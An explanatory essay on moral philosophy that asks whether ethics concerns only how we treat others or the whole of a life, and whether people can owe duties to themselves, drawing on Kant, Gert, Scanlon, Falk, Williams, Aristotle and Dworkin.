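# What we owe ourselves and what we owe others: the scope of ethics and the case for duties to oneself

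## What does it mean to owe something to yourself?

Ethics, or moral philosophy, is the study of how people ought to act and live. Most of its modern debates concern how people should treat one another. Two other disputes underlie these debates. The first is whether ethics covers only our treatment of other people or the whole conduct of a life. The second is whether a person can owe a moral duty to himself or herself. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant ranked such duties above all others in lectures quoted in Timmermann's *Kantian Duties to the Self, Explained and Defended* (2006). In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that they are impossible, and academic philosophers mostly dropped the subject for the rest of the century. Many have since returned to it, as Daniel Muñoz recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*.

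Both disputes bear on cases like this one. Peter moves to a new town and falls in with a group from a football club, who make him the butt of their jokes. They mimic his accent, send him for the drinks and pass round photographs of him asleep with a moustache drawn on his face. Peter laughs along because he would rather have this company than none. He lies to nobody, breaks no promises and has no family who would suffer because of him. Many people will still feel that something is wrong with how Peter behaves, and not only with how the others behave.

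What kind of fault is it, if it is one? Perhaps Peter does nothing wrong, since the pride he gives up is his own. Perhaps he is merely foolish and has given up too much for company. He may be failing other people, because a group that gets away with this will do it to the next newcomer. He may be living badly without failing anyone in particular, or he may be wronging himself. Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, observes that there seems to be something morally defective about a servile person, but also that if servile people sacrifice only their own interests, the rest of us seem to have no right to complain. Even if Peter is at fault, it doesn't follow that a friend may drag him away from the club against his wishes, which would be paternalism, or interfering with his choices for his own good.

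### What ethics covers

On the narrow view, morality consists only of rules about how we treat other people, and it exists to stop people from wronging one another so that they can live together. The *Cambridge Dictionary of Philosophy*, whose definition Timmermann takes as representative, describes morality as a public system "governing behavior that affects others". Allen (2013) explains in *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy?* that, on this view, sloth, willful ignorance, drug abuse and even suicide may be stupid or self-defeating, but they are immoral only if they breach a duty to someone else. If the narrow view is right, Peter's evenings raise a moral question about his friends and, at most, a practical one about Peter.

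The wide view starts instead from Socrates's question of how one should live. The answer includes treating others decently, which is important, but also the projects a person takes up, the character he forms and what he will put up with. The English philosopher Bernard Williams identified ethics with certain attempts to answer Socrates's question, as a reviewer of his *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* noted in the London Review of Books in 1985. On this view, we can ask whether Peter is living as he should even if he has wronged no one.

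The wide view holds that some ways of living are better than others, and that the difference matters ethically even when no one else is affected. It is easy to confuse this with a looser use of the word "morality", which makes no such claim and refers to whatever set of values has final authority in a person's life. Bloomfield (2019), in *Moral Point of View*, calls such a set of values a "rule of life" and points out that Gandhi and Hitler each had one.

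Most people, philosophers included, use "ethics" and "morality" more or less interchangeably, as Brink (2013) observes, and Allen does so on purpose. A minority use the two words to mark the contrast between the views. In *Morality and Happiness* (The New York Review of Books, 2011), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin says that moral standards prescribe how we ought to treat others, and ethical standards how we ought to live ourselves. He admits that many people use either word for both, but adds that they would then need some other way to make the same distinction. Williams distinguished the terms differently. By "morality" he meant a modern outlook built on impartiality and obligation, which includes Kant's duties to oneself because they are obligations. The sentence "this is an ethical matter, not a moral one" is therefore unclear unless we know which distinction the speaker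 is using.

What ethics covers does not in general settle whether anyone owes a duty to himself, or vice versa. Dworkin holds a wide view of ethics and thinks that each of us has a responsibility to live well. In his view, someone who merely passes the time until he dies, without close friendships, challenges or achievements, has failed in that responsibility, even if he enjoyed himself throughout. But Dworkin denies that we owe it to ourselves. He argues that people to whom we owe things can normally release us, whereas nobody can release himself from the responsibility to live well. He thinks it is "just important" that we live well. Williams also took the wide view, and he called duties to oneself "fraudulent items".

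If morality by definition concerns only other people, there can be no duties to oneself, and, as Timmermann remarks, Kant was guilty of a trivial confusion. But morality could instead be a code for the treatment of persons that has nothing to say about what makes a life go well. Since the agent is also a person, this definition leaves room for duties to oneself. *The Presumption of Duties to Oneself* (2025) argues along these lines that morality is impartial and can't exclude anyone from consideration without a morally relevant reason, so the burden of proof falls on those who would leave the agent out. Someone could accept this argument without being interested in Socrates's question.

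### Debts, rights and release

If Ana lends Ben five dollars for a coffee, Ben has a duty to pay her back. A duty, or obligation, is something morality requires of a person. As Schaab explains in *Binding Oneself*, duties demand a course of action, while ordinary reasons recommend one. A person who breaks a duty without excuse is open to blame in a way that a person who ignores good advice is not. Philosophers call good deeds that go beyond duty supererogatory, such as Ben buying Ana lunch one day when she is short of money. Stronger considerations can outweigh a duty without cancelling it. If Ben needs his last five dollars for a taxi to the hospital, he may keep them for now, but he still owes Ana the money.

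Ana has a right that corresponds to Ben's debt. Her claim is against Ben in particular, and he wrongs her if he never pays. Only Ana can give up the claim, which is called release or waiver. If she says "My treat", Ben no longer has to pay. Otherwise the duty is binding, in the sense that he still has a reason to pay even if he loses interest in paying or decides that Ana is rich enough already.

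Ben may also have prudential reasons to pay, which come from sensible care for his own interests over time. If he doesn't pay, Ana will not lend to him again, and their friends will hear about it. Prudence and duty often support the same act, but we can tell them apart by changing the circumstances. If Ana emigrates and forgets the loan, Ben loses his prudential reasons, but his duty stays the same. Gert and Gert note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* that even if all moral agents accepted a common code of prudence, this alone would not show that prudence was part of morality.

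The distinction matters for Peter because he may not be imprudent at all. Loneliness is bad for people, and he may have judged correctly that some company, even on these terms, leaves him better off. If so, he is not being foolish, and anyone who still finds fault with him for his own sake must appeal to something other than prudence. Schaab describes a similar case. Francis, a passionate painter, finishes his masterpiece, and his older brother George, who has always despised his painting, ridicules it. Francis destroys the picture in the hope of winning George's approval, and afterwards he blames himself. Schaab takes the aptness of this self-blame as a sign that, if there are duties to oneself, Francis has broken one. This sign is weak on its own, since people also curse themselves for missing a train, and Francis might simply miss his picture. But suppose George's approval had made Francis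 happier than the painting ever could. Many of us would still think that Francis had done something beneath him, and regret over a bad trade cannot explain that judgment.

If I owe myself five dollars, I am bound to pay, but I can also cancel the debt. In his Release Argument, Singer concludes that duties to oneself are impossible because one could cancel them at will. Some philosophers think the comparison with debts is misleading. Others accept it and defend a Self-Other Symmetry, the thesis that a person has the same basic rights against himself as against anyone else.

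### Owed to oneself, or only about oneself

Many duties that look like duties to oneself are actually owed to other people. If a nurse ought to sleep before a night shift, her duty concerns how she treats her own body. But if she stays up drinking and gives a patient the wrong dose, she has wronged the patient. Schaab, who uses the example of a health professional's rest, says that she might owe it to her patients, her employer or society at large. The same is true of Timmermann's sober pilot and Allen's lifeguard, who must keep fit to be ready for a rescue.

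Philosophers call any duty about how one treats oneself a self-regarding duty, no matter to whom one owes it. A duty to oneself, in the strict sense, is one that a person owes to himself, so he would wrong himself by breaking it. Almost everyone accepts that there are self-regarding duties, and Muñoz finds it hard even to imagine an obligation that does not in some way concern the person who has it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone owes such a duty to himself.

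A promise shows the difference most clearly. If you promise a friend that you will stop wearing ugly hats, the promise concerns only what you wear, but you owe it to your friend. She can release you from it, and she has a grievance if you wear one without asking her. For the nurse, a better test is to imagine that there are no other people. Timmermann calls genuine duties to oneself "desert-island duties" because they would still hold if a person were permanently cut off from the rest of humanity. A nurse stranded alone on an island has no patients, so her professional duty to rest lapses. If she still ought to look after herself there, and the "ought" is more than prudence, it must have some other source.

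Even then, she might not owe the duty to herself. Some philosophers think that people have some duties they owe to no one, and Dworkin's responsibility to live well seems to be one. The island test removes other people, but it cannot show that the person who remains owes the duty to herself.

To show that, one would need an account of what it is to owe something to someone, and Muñoz reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there is no agreement on one. Interest theories hold that a duty is owed to you if it is linked in the right way to what is good for you. Standing theories, which are more popular among writers on duties to oneself, hold that a duty is owed to you if it gives you control over it, meaning that you may demand that the other person comply, have a say in whether he must, or waive the duty by consenting. The choice of theory affects how strange a duty to oneself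 looks. How Peter lets the group treat him clearly affects his own good, so an interest theorist can easily accept that he owes himself better. A standing theorist has to explain how Peter can demand something of himself, and what happens when he doesn't insist on it.

### Self-care and self-respect

The supposed duties to oneself are varied. Metz (2025), in *Duties to Oneself in the Light of African Values*, lists twenty that should be fairly uncontroversial among those who believe in such duties. They include sustaining your health, not running up massive debts for inessentials, not hating yourself, challenging exploitive treatment and not associating with those who humiliate you, which would apply to Peter. Metz also gives everyday cases in which people seem to feel bound by such duties. A man annoyed at himself for overeating decides that he owes himself smaller meals and some exercise.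 Someone from a minority who let a slur pass decides to raise it later, partly to protect others and partly out of self-respect.

These two cases involve different kinds of duty. Allen divides duties to oneself into duties of self-care and duties of self-respect. Self-care means promoting one's own interests in safety, security, freedom and opportunity, and a person who makes himself ill through easily avoidable medical neglect fails in it. Self-respect means striving to be someone who acts with dignity and integrity, and Allen's example of failure is wasting most of one's time on trivial or demeaning pursuits. Hill ties self-respect more closely to rights. According to Hill (2012), *Self-respect reconsidered*, a person can lack self-respect by failing to appreciate his equal basic rights as a human being, either because he doesn't know he has them or because he values them too little. Peter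 might believe that someone like him has no standing to object, or he might know that he could object but place little value on being able to.

The two families often agree, as they do about leaving an abusive relationship, but they can also conflict. Muñoz's examples are hard ones: safe and profitable sex work that lifts someone out of poverty, or a painless suicide that spares a dying person a terrible end. People who think such acts degrading will say that self-respect forbids them, but care for one's own interests may favour them. Peter could face the same conflict. Suppose that one of the men at the club finds him a good job, that he sleeps better now that he has somewhere to go on Saturdays, and that he can have these benefits only by putting up with the mockery. Care for his own interests then gives him a reason to stay, even though self-respect gives him a reason to leave.

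Philosophers who accept one family often reject the other. Kant, whose list of duties to oneself is the most famous, said in his lectures that these duties have nothing to do with well-being or earthly happiness. Utilitarians, who hold that morality is only about well-being, can accept at most duties of self-care. A Kantian and a utilitarian might both say that Peter owes it to himself to walk out, but the utilitarian would have to change the answer on learning that he was happier where he was.

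## Why think morality is only about how we treat other people?

On the narrow view, the Kantian and the utilitarian are both mistaken about Peter, because only the men who mock him are open to moral criticism. The philosopher Catherine Wilson similarly describes morality as dealing with "relations between Person 1 and Person 2", where one person's pursuit of his aims burdens the other. She allows that people can perhaps behave immorally towards themselves too, but she wants to get clear about how we treat other people first. Many philosophers would deny that people can behave immorally towards themselves at all.

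### Rules against harming others

The American philosopher Bernard Gert defined morality as an informal public system. A system is public if everyone it applies to can know its rules and can follow them without being irrational. Games are often public systems too, but players can usually quit a game, while morality applies to everyone who understands it and can guide their conduct by it, whether or not they want to take part. Morality is informal because, like a pickup game of basketball, it has no referee. The players have to settle among themselves what counts as a foul, and people sometimes have to live with moral disagreements that nobody has the authority to settle.

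Gert held that this system covers only behaviour that affects others and that its aim is to lessen harm. His rules prohibit killing, causing pain, deceiving and breaking promises, among other things. They explain why Ben must pay Ana back, and why nobody may cheat a stranger to pay for a fantastic holiday. Gert thought morality encourages charity but does not require it, so Ben does nothing immoral if he never buys Ana lunch. The rules do not cover most of the decisions people make, such as what work to do, whether to drink alone in the evenings and how much contempt to put up with. They can still apply to some conduct that seems private, since a person who buys illegal drugs supports a trade that harms others.

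But a person can do all four prohibited things to himself. He can take his own life, cut himself, deceive himself about his marriage and break his resolutions. Gert's list excludes these acts only because he applies it to conduct that affects others, and he needs a reason for that restriction. He held that morality is the guide all rational people would put forward for everyone if they were seeking agreement and relied only on beliefs they all share, such as that they are fallible and vulnerable. Each of them has an obvious interest in a rule that forbids others from injuring him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard and Joshua Gert doubt that everyone would put forward rules about behaviour that does not affect them at all. They suspect that belief in such rules is left over from a time when people did not clearly separate morality from obedience to God.

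The suspicion about religion may be right about some believers, but it doesn't apply to Kant, who based duties to oneself on his account of rationality. The argument from agreement is better, but it covers only what each of us wants from other people's conduct, and the same people might also want protection against themselves. Someone who knows he is fallible knows he may ruin his own life as easily as his neighbour's, so he might endorse a rule against ruining his own. The Gerts themselves conclude that the restriction to others is probably not part of the definition of morality, even if the correct moral theory turns out to entail it.

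The philosopher Kurt Baier held that a person alone in the world would have no moral duties. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958) he took the goal of morality to be "the good of everyone alike". On this picture, moral rules restrain each person's pursuit of his own interests where it would burden other people too much. If there are no other people, and never will be, the rules have nothing to restrain. A castaway who eats all his stores in the first week is foolish, but he has not taken more than his share. Baier thus denies that there are what Timmermann calls desert-island duties. His claim is weak evidence for the narrow view, because anyone who thinks that the castaway wrongs himself by drinking himself to death will disagree about the case. But it does make clear that, on the narrow view, a castaway who spends thirty years in a stupor has no moral failing on that account.

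### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a test of wrongness in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As Nagel quotes it in a review, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles for regulating behaviour "that no one could reasonably reject". Scanlon imagines people who want to reach an agreement, know the relevant facts and are under no pressure to accept bad terms.

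Suppose the men at Peter's club want to know whether they may pass round their photographs of him. They should consider a principle that would allow it, such as "people may humiliate a newcomer for fun", and ask who would have reason to object. The newcomer would, because he would be humiliated. Under a principle that forbids it, the men would lose a few laughs. His objection is much stronger than theirs, so he can reasonably reject the permissive principle, and the act is wrong. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls this kind of justification "interactive" because whether one person's reasons are good enough depends on the reasons of people in other positions.

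We can also test Peter's own conduct by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows people to put up with mockery for the sake of company. The next newcomer might object that Peter's laughter encourages the others. If there will be no next newcomer, it is hard to see who else could reasonably reject the principle, so Peter owes nobody else a different response.

Scanlon gives a reason for leaving Peter out. He asks why we should treat moral standards as normally overriding our other concerns, and answers that standards we can justify to everyone are a way of living with others that we have good reason to accept. He thinks the scope of morality depends on how we answer that question. If morality's authority came from God's commands, it could extend to anything God chose to command, including what a person does alone in his room. Scanlon instead bases it on the value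 of being able to justify ourselves to others, which he thinks also gives us a reason to care about acting rightly, so it extends only to what others could ask us to justify.

This is the most promising defence of the narrow view, but Scanlon uses it to defend a more modest claim. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), he recalls that by the time he wrote his 1998 book, he had realised that people call some things moral faults that his theory does not cover, such as not caring about developing one's talents, not caring about one's children, and some attitudes towards sex. He concluded that people use "morality" more broadly than he did, and that he was explaining only the part he called "what we owe to each other".

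Derek Parfit suggested that limiting Scanlon's theory to part of morality makes it trivial, because it would then explain whatever part happens to fit it. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, likewise says that Scanlon has to show that his border follows the "natural contours of the moral terrain". Scanlon replies with what he calls the remorse test: the reasons to care about faults such as wasting a talent differ from the reasons to care about wronging someone, so the two belong to different subjects. This seems right about promises and talents, since someone who has broken a promise has a person to answer to, whereas someone who has wasted a talent may not. But the difference shows only that there is more than one kind of moral fault, so the claim that morality is *only* about other people needs a further argument.

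### What moral codes are for

Scientists who study morality often define it by its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who describes it as a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals gain the benefits of cooperation. Oliver Scott Curry also defines morality by the problems of cooperation it solves. He notes that rules about kinship, exchange and resolving conflicts appear in virtually all societies, and argues that many of them have precursors in animal behaviour. If moral codes exist to make cooperation possible, a rule about how a hermit lives seems to have no place in one.

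Bernard Williams, who took the wide view, accepted part of this. Queloz reconstructs his reasoning in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics* (2024). Any society has to encourage people to consider one another's interests, so it has to distinguish acts that take account of others from acts that serve only the agent. It also has to pay attention to motives. A man who gives to charity only to improve his reputation at the Rotary Club will stop giving when nobody is watching, whereas a man who gives out of sympathy will probably do it again. So societies praise sympathy and not the pursuit of reputation, and this is how they come to distinguish the moral from the merely self-interested.

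An obvious difficulty is that some moral codes do not serve cooperation. A code can value group loyalty so highly that its followers see nothing immoral in seriously harming innocent outsiders. Many people also condemn acts that harm nobody, such as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's examples of flag-burning and cannibalism. Defenders can reply that cooperation is still the function of codes that fail to serve it, just as pumping is still the function of a diseased heart that pumps badly. But pumping is the function of hearts because it explains why animals have them. To say the same of codes of purity or honour, defenders would have to show that those codes exist because they helped people cooperate, and a good explanation of promise-keeping does not show that. Laws also reduce conflict and help people cooperate, so this function does not distinguish morality from law.

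Even if moral codes exist for the sake of cooperation, they could still include duties to oneself. A society has reason to discourage private drunkenness, because drunkards make unreliable partners, and it might do so most effectively by teaching children that they owe it to themselves to stay sober. The original purpose of a practice also doesn't limit what people may later do with it. Writing began largely as a way of keeping accounts, but that is no reason not to use it for poetry.

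Williams's argument also supports only a rough distinction between moral virtues and other kinds of human excellence. A society that needs to favour consideration for others can manage without a sharp boundary, as the Greeks did, according to Queloz. Williams thought modern moralists had turned this useful but hazy contrast into a division of all motives into moral and prudential ones, which leaves out "almost everything", including love of a particular person, devotion to a cause and a sense that something is funny.

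### Shared rules and rival ideals

Perhaps morality should be kept narrow because people will never agree about how to live. P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961) draws the contrast behind this argument, between social morality and the pictures people form of an ideal life. These may be pictures of self-obliterating service, personal honour, contemplation and retreat, or power. One person may feel the pull of several at different times, and may hope that others will live out the ideals he can't combine with his own. Strawson thought that nobody could fit these pictures together, and he called the ethical the region "where there are truths but no truth". His example is the failed friendship between Bertrand Russell and D. H. Lawrence. An observer may think that Russell speaks for civilisation and Lawrence for life, and that both are right, without any hope of reconciling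 them.

People need one another to pursue their ideals, whatever those are, and no society can exist unless its members regularly follow some rules. Strawson considers a minimal interpretation on which morality consists of just these rules and is a kind of public convenience. A monk and a stockbroker can both accept a rule against theft, although neither would want the other's life. An advocate of the narrow view can add that people who have to live together should limit morality to such rules and leave the rest to each person's taste.

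Strawson found the minimal interpretation useful but inadequate. A slave whose society protects none of his interests may be obliged to obey its rules, but he is hardly *morally* obliged to. For Strawson, a demand on the slave is moral only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on others in his interest, and only if people in general acknowledge some of these demands as obligations and not just as threats. He thought almost any such system would include justice, some duty to help and not to injure others, and some honesty. This is close to Gert's list, except that Gert makes helping optional.

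The appeal to disagreement is a weak argument for the narrow view, because people also disagree about how to treat others. They have argued about abortion for generations, and the Gerts cite it as a question that the moral system leaves unsettled, yet nobody concludes that it isn't a moral question. And people largely agree on some questions about how to treat oneself, since few of any outlook would recommend a life of self-hatred or permanent stupor. Disagreement therefore doesn't separate questions about others from questions about oneself.

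The appeal to disagreement does count against duties that depend on one particular ideal. Someone who admires a life of self-obliterating service will not accept that self-respect requires everyone to insist on their rights, and may even find Peter's patience saintly. Strawson's contrast also gives us a reason not to impose our ideals on one another, and he says that a person who sympathises with several ideals will be most at home in a liberal society. John Stuart Mill likewise wanted society to leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves. But it may be wrong for us to make Peter leave the club even if he ought to leave. Strawson did not deny this. He thought that ideals can govern choices "of the greatest importance" to people, and doubted only whether to call them moral.

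### What "wrong" means

That leaves the possibility that the narrow view is true because of what the words mean. The philosopher W. D. Falk gives this argument to a character called Out in "Morality, Self, and Others" (1963), which Bloomfield (2008) reprints in *Morality and Self-Interest*. Out is debating In, whose tutor taught him to keep his word, to work, to give up drink and not to waste his best years. Out replies that this was not a moral education, since nobody speaks of a moral duty to do things for one's own sake, and we call a man who neglects himself unwise or rash, but not bad. Out says that being slack about brushing one's own teeth is a very different offence from being negligent about providing dentures for others.

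Some theories of moral judgment fit what Out says. Mill held that an act is wrong only if it ought to be punished, and the American philosopher Allan Gibbard explains moral judgments as judgments about when guilt and anger are appropriate. Other people are rarely entitled to be angry with someone who has harmed only himself. It is less clear whether he should feel guilty. Francis, who destroyed his painting to please his brother, blames himself, and if his guilt is appropriate, then so is at least one of the two feelings Gibbard associates with wrongness.

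Ordinary usage is less uniform than Out suggests. In points out that we call an improvident man morally weak and speak of the moral courage it takes to stick to a vocation. Scanlon observes that when a newspaper questions a politician's morals, readers know at once that the story is about sex, yet some people think sex raises no moral issue unless it involves something like coercion or a broken promise. He takes such disputes to suggest that people disagree about what moral wrongness is, as well as about which acts are wrong.

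Even if everyone used the word "moral" in the same way, that would not settle what matters. In compares Out's argument to a remark about lay analysts, who practise psychoanalysis without a medical degree. By definition, no lay analyst is a doctor, but it does not follow that lay analysts cannot cure people. Similarly, we could agree to use "moral" only for duties to others, and some of the things people ought to do for their own sakes might still be just as binding.

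### Falk's challenge

Falk argues that some of them are. Out first responds that reasons of this kind are only prudence, but prudence is the habit of playing safe, and looking after oneself sometimes requires taking risks. A patient who undergoes a dangerous operation when he could live on with a disability may be doing the best thing for himself, but this takes courage and is not prudent.

Out also claims that duties to others bind us in a way that personal reasons do not. If I ought to save because I want to be secure, I can escape the requirement by no longer caring about security, but if I ought to save because I ought to provide for my children, I can't escape it by losing interest in them. Falk agrees that most personal reasons are weaker in this way, but denies that all of them are. He imagines a woman tied to a demanding parent. It could be sound advice to tell her, "You ought to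 consider yourself, and so break away now". The advice applies even though she shrinks from leaving, so it does not depend on what she feels like doing. It may also override the claims of her parent, who will suffer when she leaves. Here a rule that she follows for her own sake has the same authority as a social one.

Falk thinks duties to others usually seem stricter because we tell people what they ought to do when they need pushing, and most people need more pushing to care about others than to care about themselves. We might tell a convalescent that he ought to eat his breakfast, but we wouldn't say it to a healthy man. Falk asks us to imagine creatures with the opposite psychology, who care about others as readily as we care about ourselves but have to make an effort to consider their own good. Their sternest duties would mostly be duties to look after themselves, and their morality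 would protect individuals from being overwhelmed by their social feelings. If this is right, our morality looks social because of what human beings are like, and not because only other people's interests can bind us.

The best reply is about accountability. Other people have a stake in how I treat them, so they may ask me to justify myself and blame me if I can't. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose distinction between "ought" and "obligation" Falk discusses, held that an obligation is a liability that arises from a social rule or from claims others have against us, as when we make a promise. "Ought" may mean only that something is the best or most reasonable thing to do. So there may be things a castaway ought to do but has no obligation to do. Likewise, the woman may have excellent reasons to leave her parent, but no one can hold her to it.

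Falk answers that others may hold me to account because I already ought to consider them, and their blame cannot create that obligation. A reflective person does not need fear of blame as an extra reason to do what he thinks he should, so he should feel no relief on learning that nobody will blame him for neglecting himself. Falk thinks we miss this because we first meet morality as children, through demands that our parents back up with smiles and frowns, and we go on expecting every moral requirement to be somebody's demand.

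This answer would succeed if accountability were only a matter of approval and disapproval, but it involves more. Ana would have a claim to her five dollars even if she were too shy to mention it, so the claim is not a threat. It is also part of the reason Ben must pay, not just a reminder of a duty he would have had anyway. Falk's example of the woman shows that a person can have a binding and overriding reason to put herself first, but not that she has a claim against herself like the one Ana has against Ben. If she stays with her parent out of guilt and habit, she may fail to do what she most ought to do, but it remains unclear whether she has wronged anyone.

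## Why think ethics covers the whole of a good life?

Falk's woman has one decision to make, which is whether to leave her parent. Her parent's needs, her health, her plans and the years she has already given up all bear on it. Sorting these considerations into moral and personal ones won't settle the matter, because she will still have to decide which should prevail. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams argues that practical decisions always come down to a single question, what one should do, all things considered. Someone can also ask what she should do from a moral or financial point of view, or with only her family in mind, but these are partial inquiries. Socrates's question of how one should live is the same question, asked about a whole life.

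Williams thought Socrates's question was a better place to begin than "What is our duty?" or "How can we be happy?", because those assume too much. Its "should" is the ordinary one in "What should I do now?" and has no special moral sense. A person can ask Socrates's question without assuming that the answer will mostly concern other people's claims, or that it won't concern them at all.

Scanlon could accept all this, since he set out to explain only part of the answer. An advocate of the wide view also needs standards for the rest, and Williams offers limited support here. He granted that "ethical" could apply to any intelligible answer to Socrates, but he preferred to keep the word for considerations that involve the needs, claims and lives of other people, which he contrasted with bald egoism. Aristotle says more about how a person can live badly when nobody else is involved.

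### Aristotle on virtue and self-love

Aristotle held that human beings, like flute-players and carpenters, have a characteristic activity. For human beings it is living by reason, and a good human life consists in doing this well, which means exercising the virtues. A virtue is a settled disposition to feel and choose as one should. His word for such a life, *eudaimonia*, is usually translated as "happiness", but he meant an activity rather than a mood. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that happiness comes about as a person lives and is not something one has from the start, like a piece of property.

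Some virtues, such as justice and generosity, mainly concern other people, but temperance concerns the pleasures of food, drink and sex, and a glutton who dines alone at his own expense lacks it. Aristotle, as Queloz points out, divided excellences of character from excellences of intellect, and thought that one excellence of intellect, practical wisdom, was necessary for those of character. He did not single out the virtues that concern others as the moral ones. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, noticed that people praise wit, industry and equanimity alongside the virtues they call moral, and thought the difference between the two groups merely "grammatical".

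Aristotle thinks intemperance spoils a person's life, and not just his health, because it sets him against himself. A good man wants the same things with his whole soul, enjoys his own company and has little to regret. Weak-willed people choose what is pleasant but harmful over what they think good, and others fail, through cowardice or laziness, to do what they think best for themselves. Peter is like this if he knows he should leave the club but can't face an empty Saturday.

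The account works less well if Peter sees nothing wrong with his evenings. To find fault with him, Aristotle must appeal to his own view of what human beings are for, which few modern philosophers accept. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, explains that Williams was broadly sympathetic to Aristotle but thought that the psychology underlying Aristotle's ethics was already partly ethical. If so, that psychology contains no neutral facts about human nature that could persuade someone who rejects Aristotle's ideals.

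Aristotle's discussion of self-love depends less on that picture. People use "self-lover" as a reproach, yet they also say that a man should love his best friend most, and each man is his own best friend because he most reliably wishes himself well for his own sake. Aristotle resolves the conflict by looking at what different self-lovers give themselves. People rightly criticise those who take more than their share of money, honours and bodily pleasures. Because most people compete for these things, the greedy man gains at his neighbours' expense, and he does it to satisfy his appetites. The good man also claims the best for himself, but he claims fine and noble action, and he satisfies his reason. Aristotle thinks that reason is what a man most truly is, much as a city is most truly its governing body, so he concludes that the good man loves himself more than the greedy man does.

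Self-love of this kind does not stop someone from giving up his money, or even his life, for a friend. The friend gets the money, and the giver gets the noble deed, which Aristotle counts as the greater good. This invites the charge that his generosity is selfish, which is a question about motives. A simpler doubt is whether Aristotle is right about what it is to treat oneself well. A drunkard could say that his thirst is as much a part of him as his judgment, so he treats himself well by satisfying it. Aristotle's best evidence against him is that people who live like this often soon regret having enjoyed themselves. Many drunkards would recognise that regret, but the evidence doesn't apply to one who is content.

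### Williams and the morality system

Williams thought that modern moral thinking had lost this breadth. He called the narrower outlook "the morality system" and also "the peculiar institution", the American slave states' euphemism for slavery. He thought that Kant gave the purest statement of it but that almost all of us share it in part. Taylor (2012), in *A most peculiar institution*, describes the morality system as a sub-system of ethics that people have mistaken for the whole. Queloz (2022), in *A Shelter from Luck*, warns that descriptions of the system can turn into a "laundry list" of things Williams disliked. But most of its features follow from one special notion of obligation.

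In the morality system, an obligation is a conclusion about what to do, so it must be something the person can do. Nobody can do two incompatible things, so obligations never really conflict. If two seem to, one of them is not a real obligation. Obligations are also inescapable, since they bind even people who would prefer to live outside the system. Anyone who breaks one deserves blame, and should blame himself, but only for what he did voluntarily. Williams thought this last feature expressed a hope that life might be fair in the end, because moral worth would depend only on the will, while talent, charm and happiness depend on luck.

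The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) uses the case of a ship's officer in an overcrowded lifeboat to test the claim that obligations cannot conflict. The officer beats drowning people away with an oar, which saves as many lives as anyone could have saved. If the claim is true, he has broken no obligation, and his later torment looks irrational. Williams acknowledges that defenders of the system can allow the officer to feel dreadful, provided he calls the feeling regret and not remorse. But then he should feel the same about what he did as he would about something he had merely watched. Williams thought this leaves out an important part of ethical life, because it matters to the officer that *he* swung the oar.

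The system also tends to spread. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend, and on the same afternoon you get a unique chance to further an important cause. You might reasonably take the chance. But if breaking an obligation always deserves blame unless a stricter obligation overrides it, you must have been obliged to help the cause. And if every particular obligation comes from a general one, you must have had a general obligation to help good causes when especially good opportunities arise. Williams thought this suggestion weak. If you accepted it, he argued, you would always have some general obligation to do good with a free afternoon. To spend the afternoon as you liked, you would need a competing obligation, "one of those fraudulent items, a duty to myself".

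Williams would rather say that the cause was important enough to outweigh the promise, and leave it at that. In his view, obligations are considerations that people give high priority so that they can rely on one another. They need to count on not being killed, used or lied to, and in an emergency they need help from whoever is at hand. Promises extend this reliability to matters that may be trivial in themselves, such as a visit on Sunday. This reliability is valuable, but other things matter too, and sometimes they matter more.

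A person can also feel that he must do something without being obliged to do it. Someone who does a heroic deed may feel that he has no alternative, while recognising that nobody could have demanded it of him or blamed him for refusing. He may likewise conclude that he must do something for the sake of art or to protect himself. Williams's best-known example is a fictionalised Gauguin, who leaves his family because painting matters more to him. Williams thought that only success could justify this choice, and that we have reason to be grateful that not everybody is always moral. The example is less persuasive than the broken visit, because we can be glad of the paintings and still think that Gauguin should have stayed, just as we can be glad of a child whose conception involved a betrayal.

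Williams's complaint about free afternoons does not apply to every version of the narrow view, because anyone who keeps Gert's rules can spend the afternoon as he pleases. Williams can still object that calling the rest of life non-moral, as Gert does, tells us very little about it. The painter's vocation, the hero's "must" and a craving for marmalade all fall outside Gert's rules, but they have little else in common.

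### Dworkin on living well

For the rest of life, Dworkin proposes ethical standards, which concern how we live ourselves. Dworkin (2015), in *Justice for Hedgehogs to Debate*, credits Williams with the terms "ethical" and "moral", although the two men drew the line between them in different places. Dworkin bases his ethical standards on two principles of dignity. One of them, the principle of self-respect, requires each person to treat it as important that he make a success of his life. He should want success because he sees that it is important, rather than think it important because he happens to want it. Hearsay quotes Dworkin as saying that a life should be "a successful performance rather than a wasted opportunity".

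The principle of authenticity makes each person responsible for his own life, including judging what would count as success in it. The review of *Justice for Hedgehogs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as making one's own moral judgments and accepting accountability for acting on them. Someone who becomes a surgeon only because his father chose it may do valuable work and still fall short of this principle. The review adds that Dworkin's kind of self-respect does not depend on achievement, because it consists in caring how one lives. But the reviewer doubts that it can survive constant failure. A person who cares about living up to her ideals but never does may lose her self-respect.

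Dworkin distinguishes living well from having a good life. An artist who could have prospered by painting conventional pictures stakes everything on a new style, and his pictures turn out worse than they would have been. His life is less good than it could have been, but if he was right to take the risk, he lived well. Dworkin compares living well to a brilliant dive, whose value does not depend on anything it leaves behind. A Medici prince, by contrast, gains pleasure, cultivation and achievement by murder and betrayal. Dworkin allows that the prince has a good life but says that he does not live well, because living well means seeking a good life within the limits that human dignity sets.

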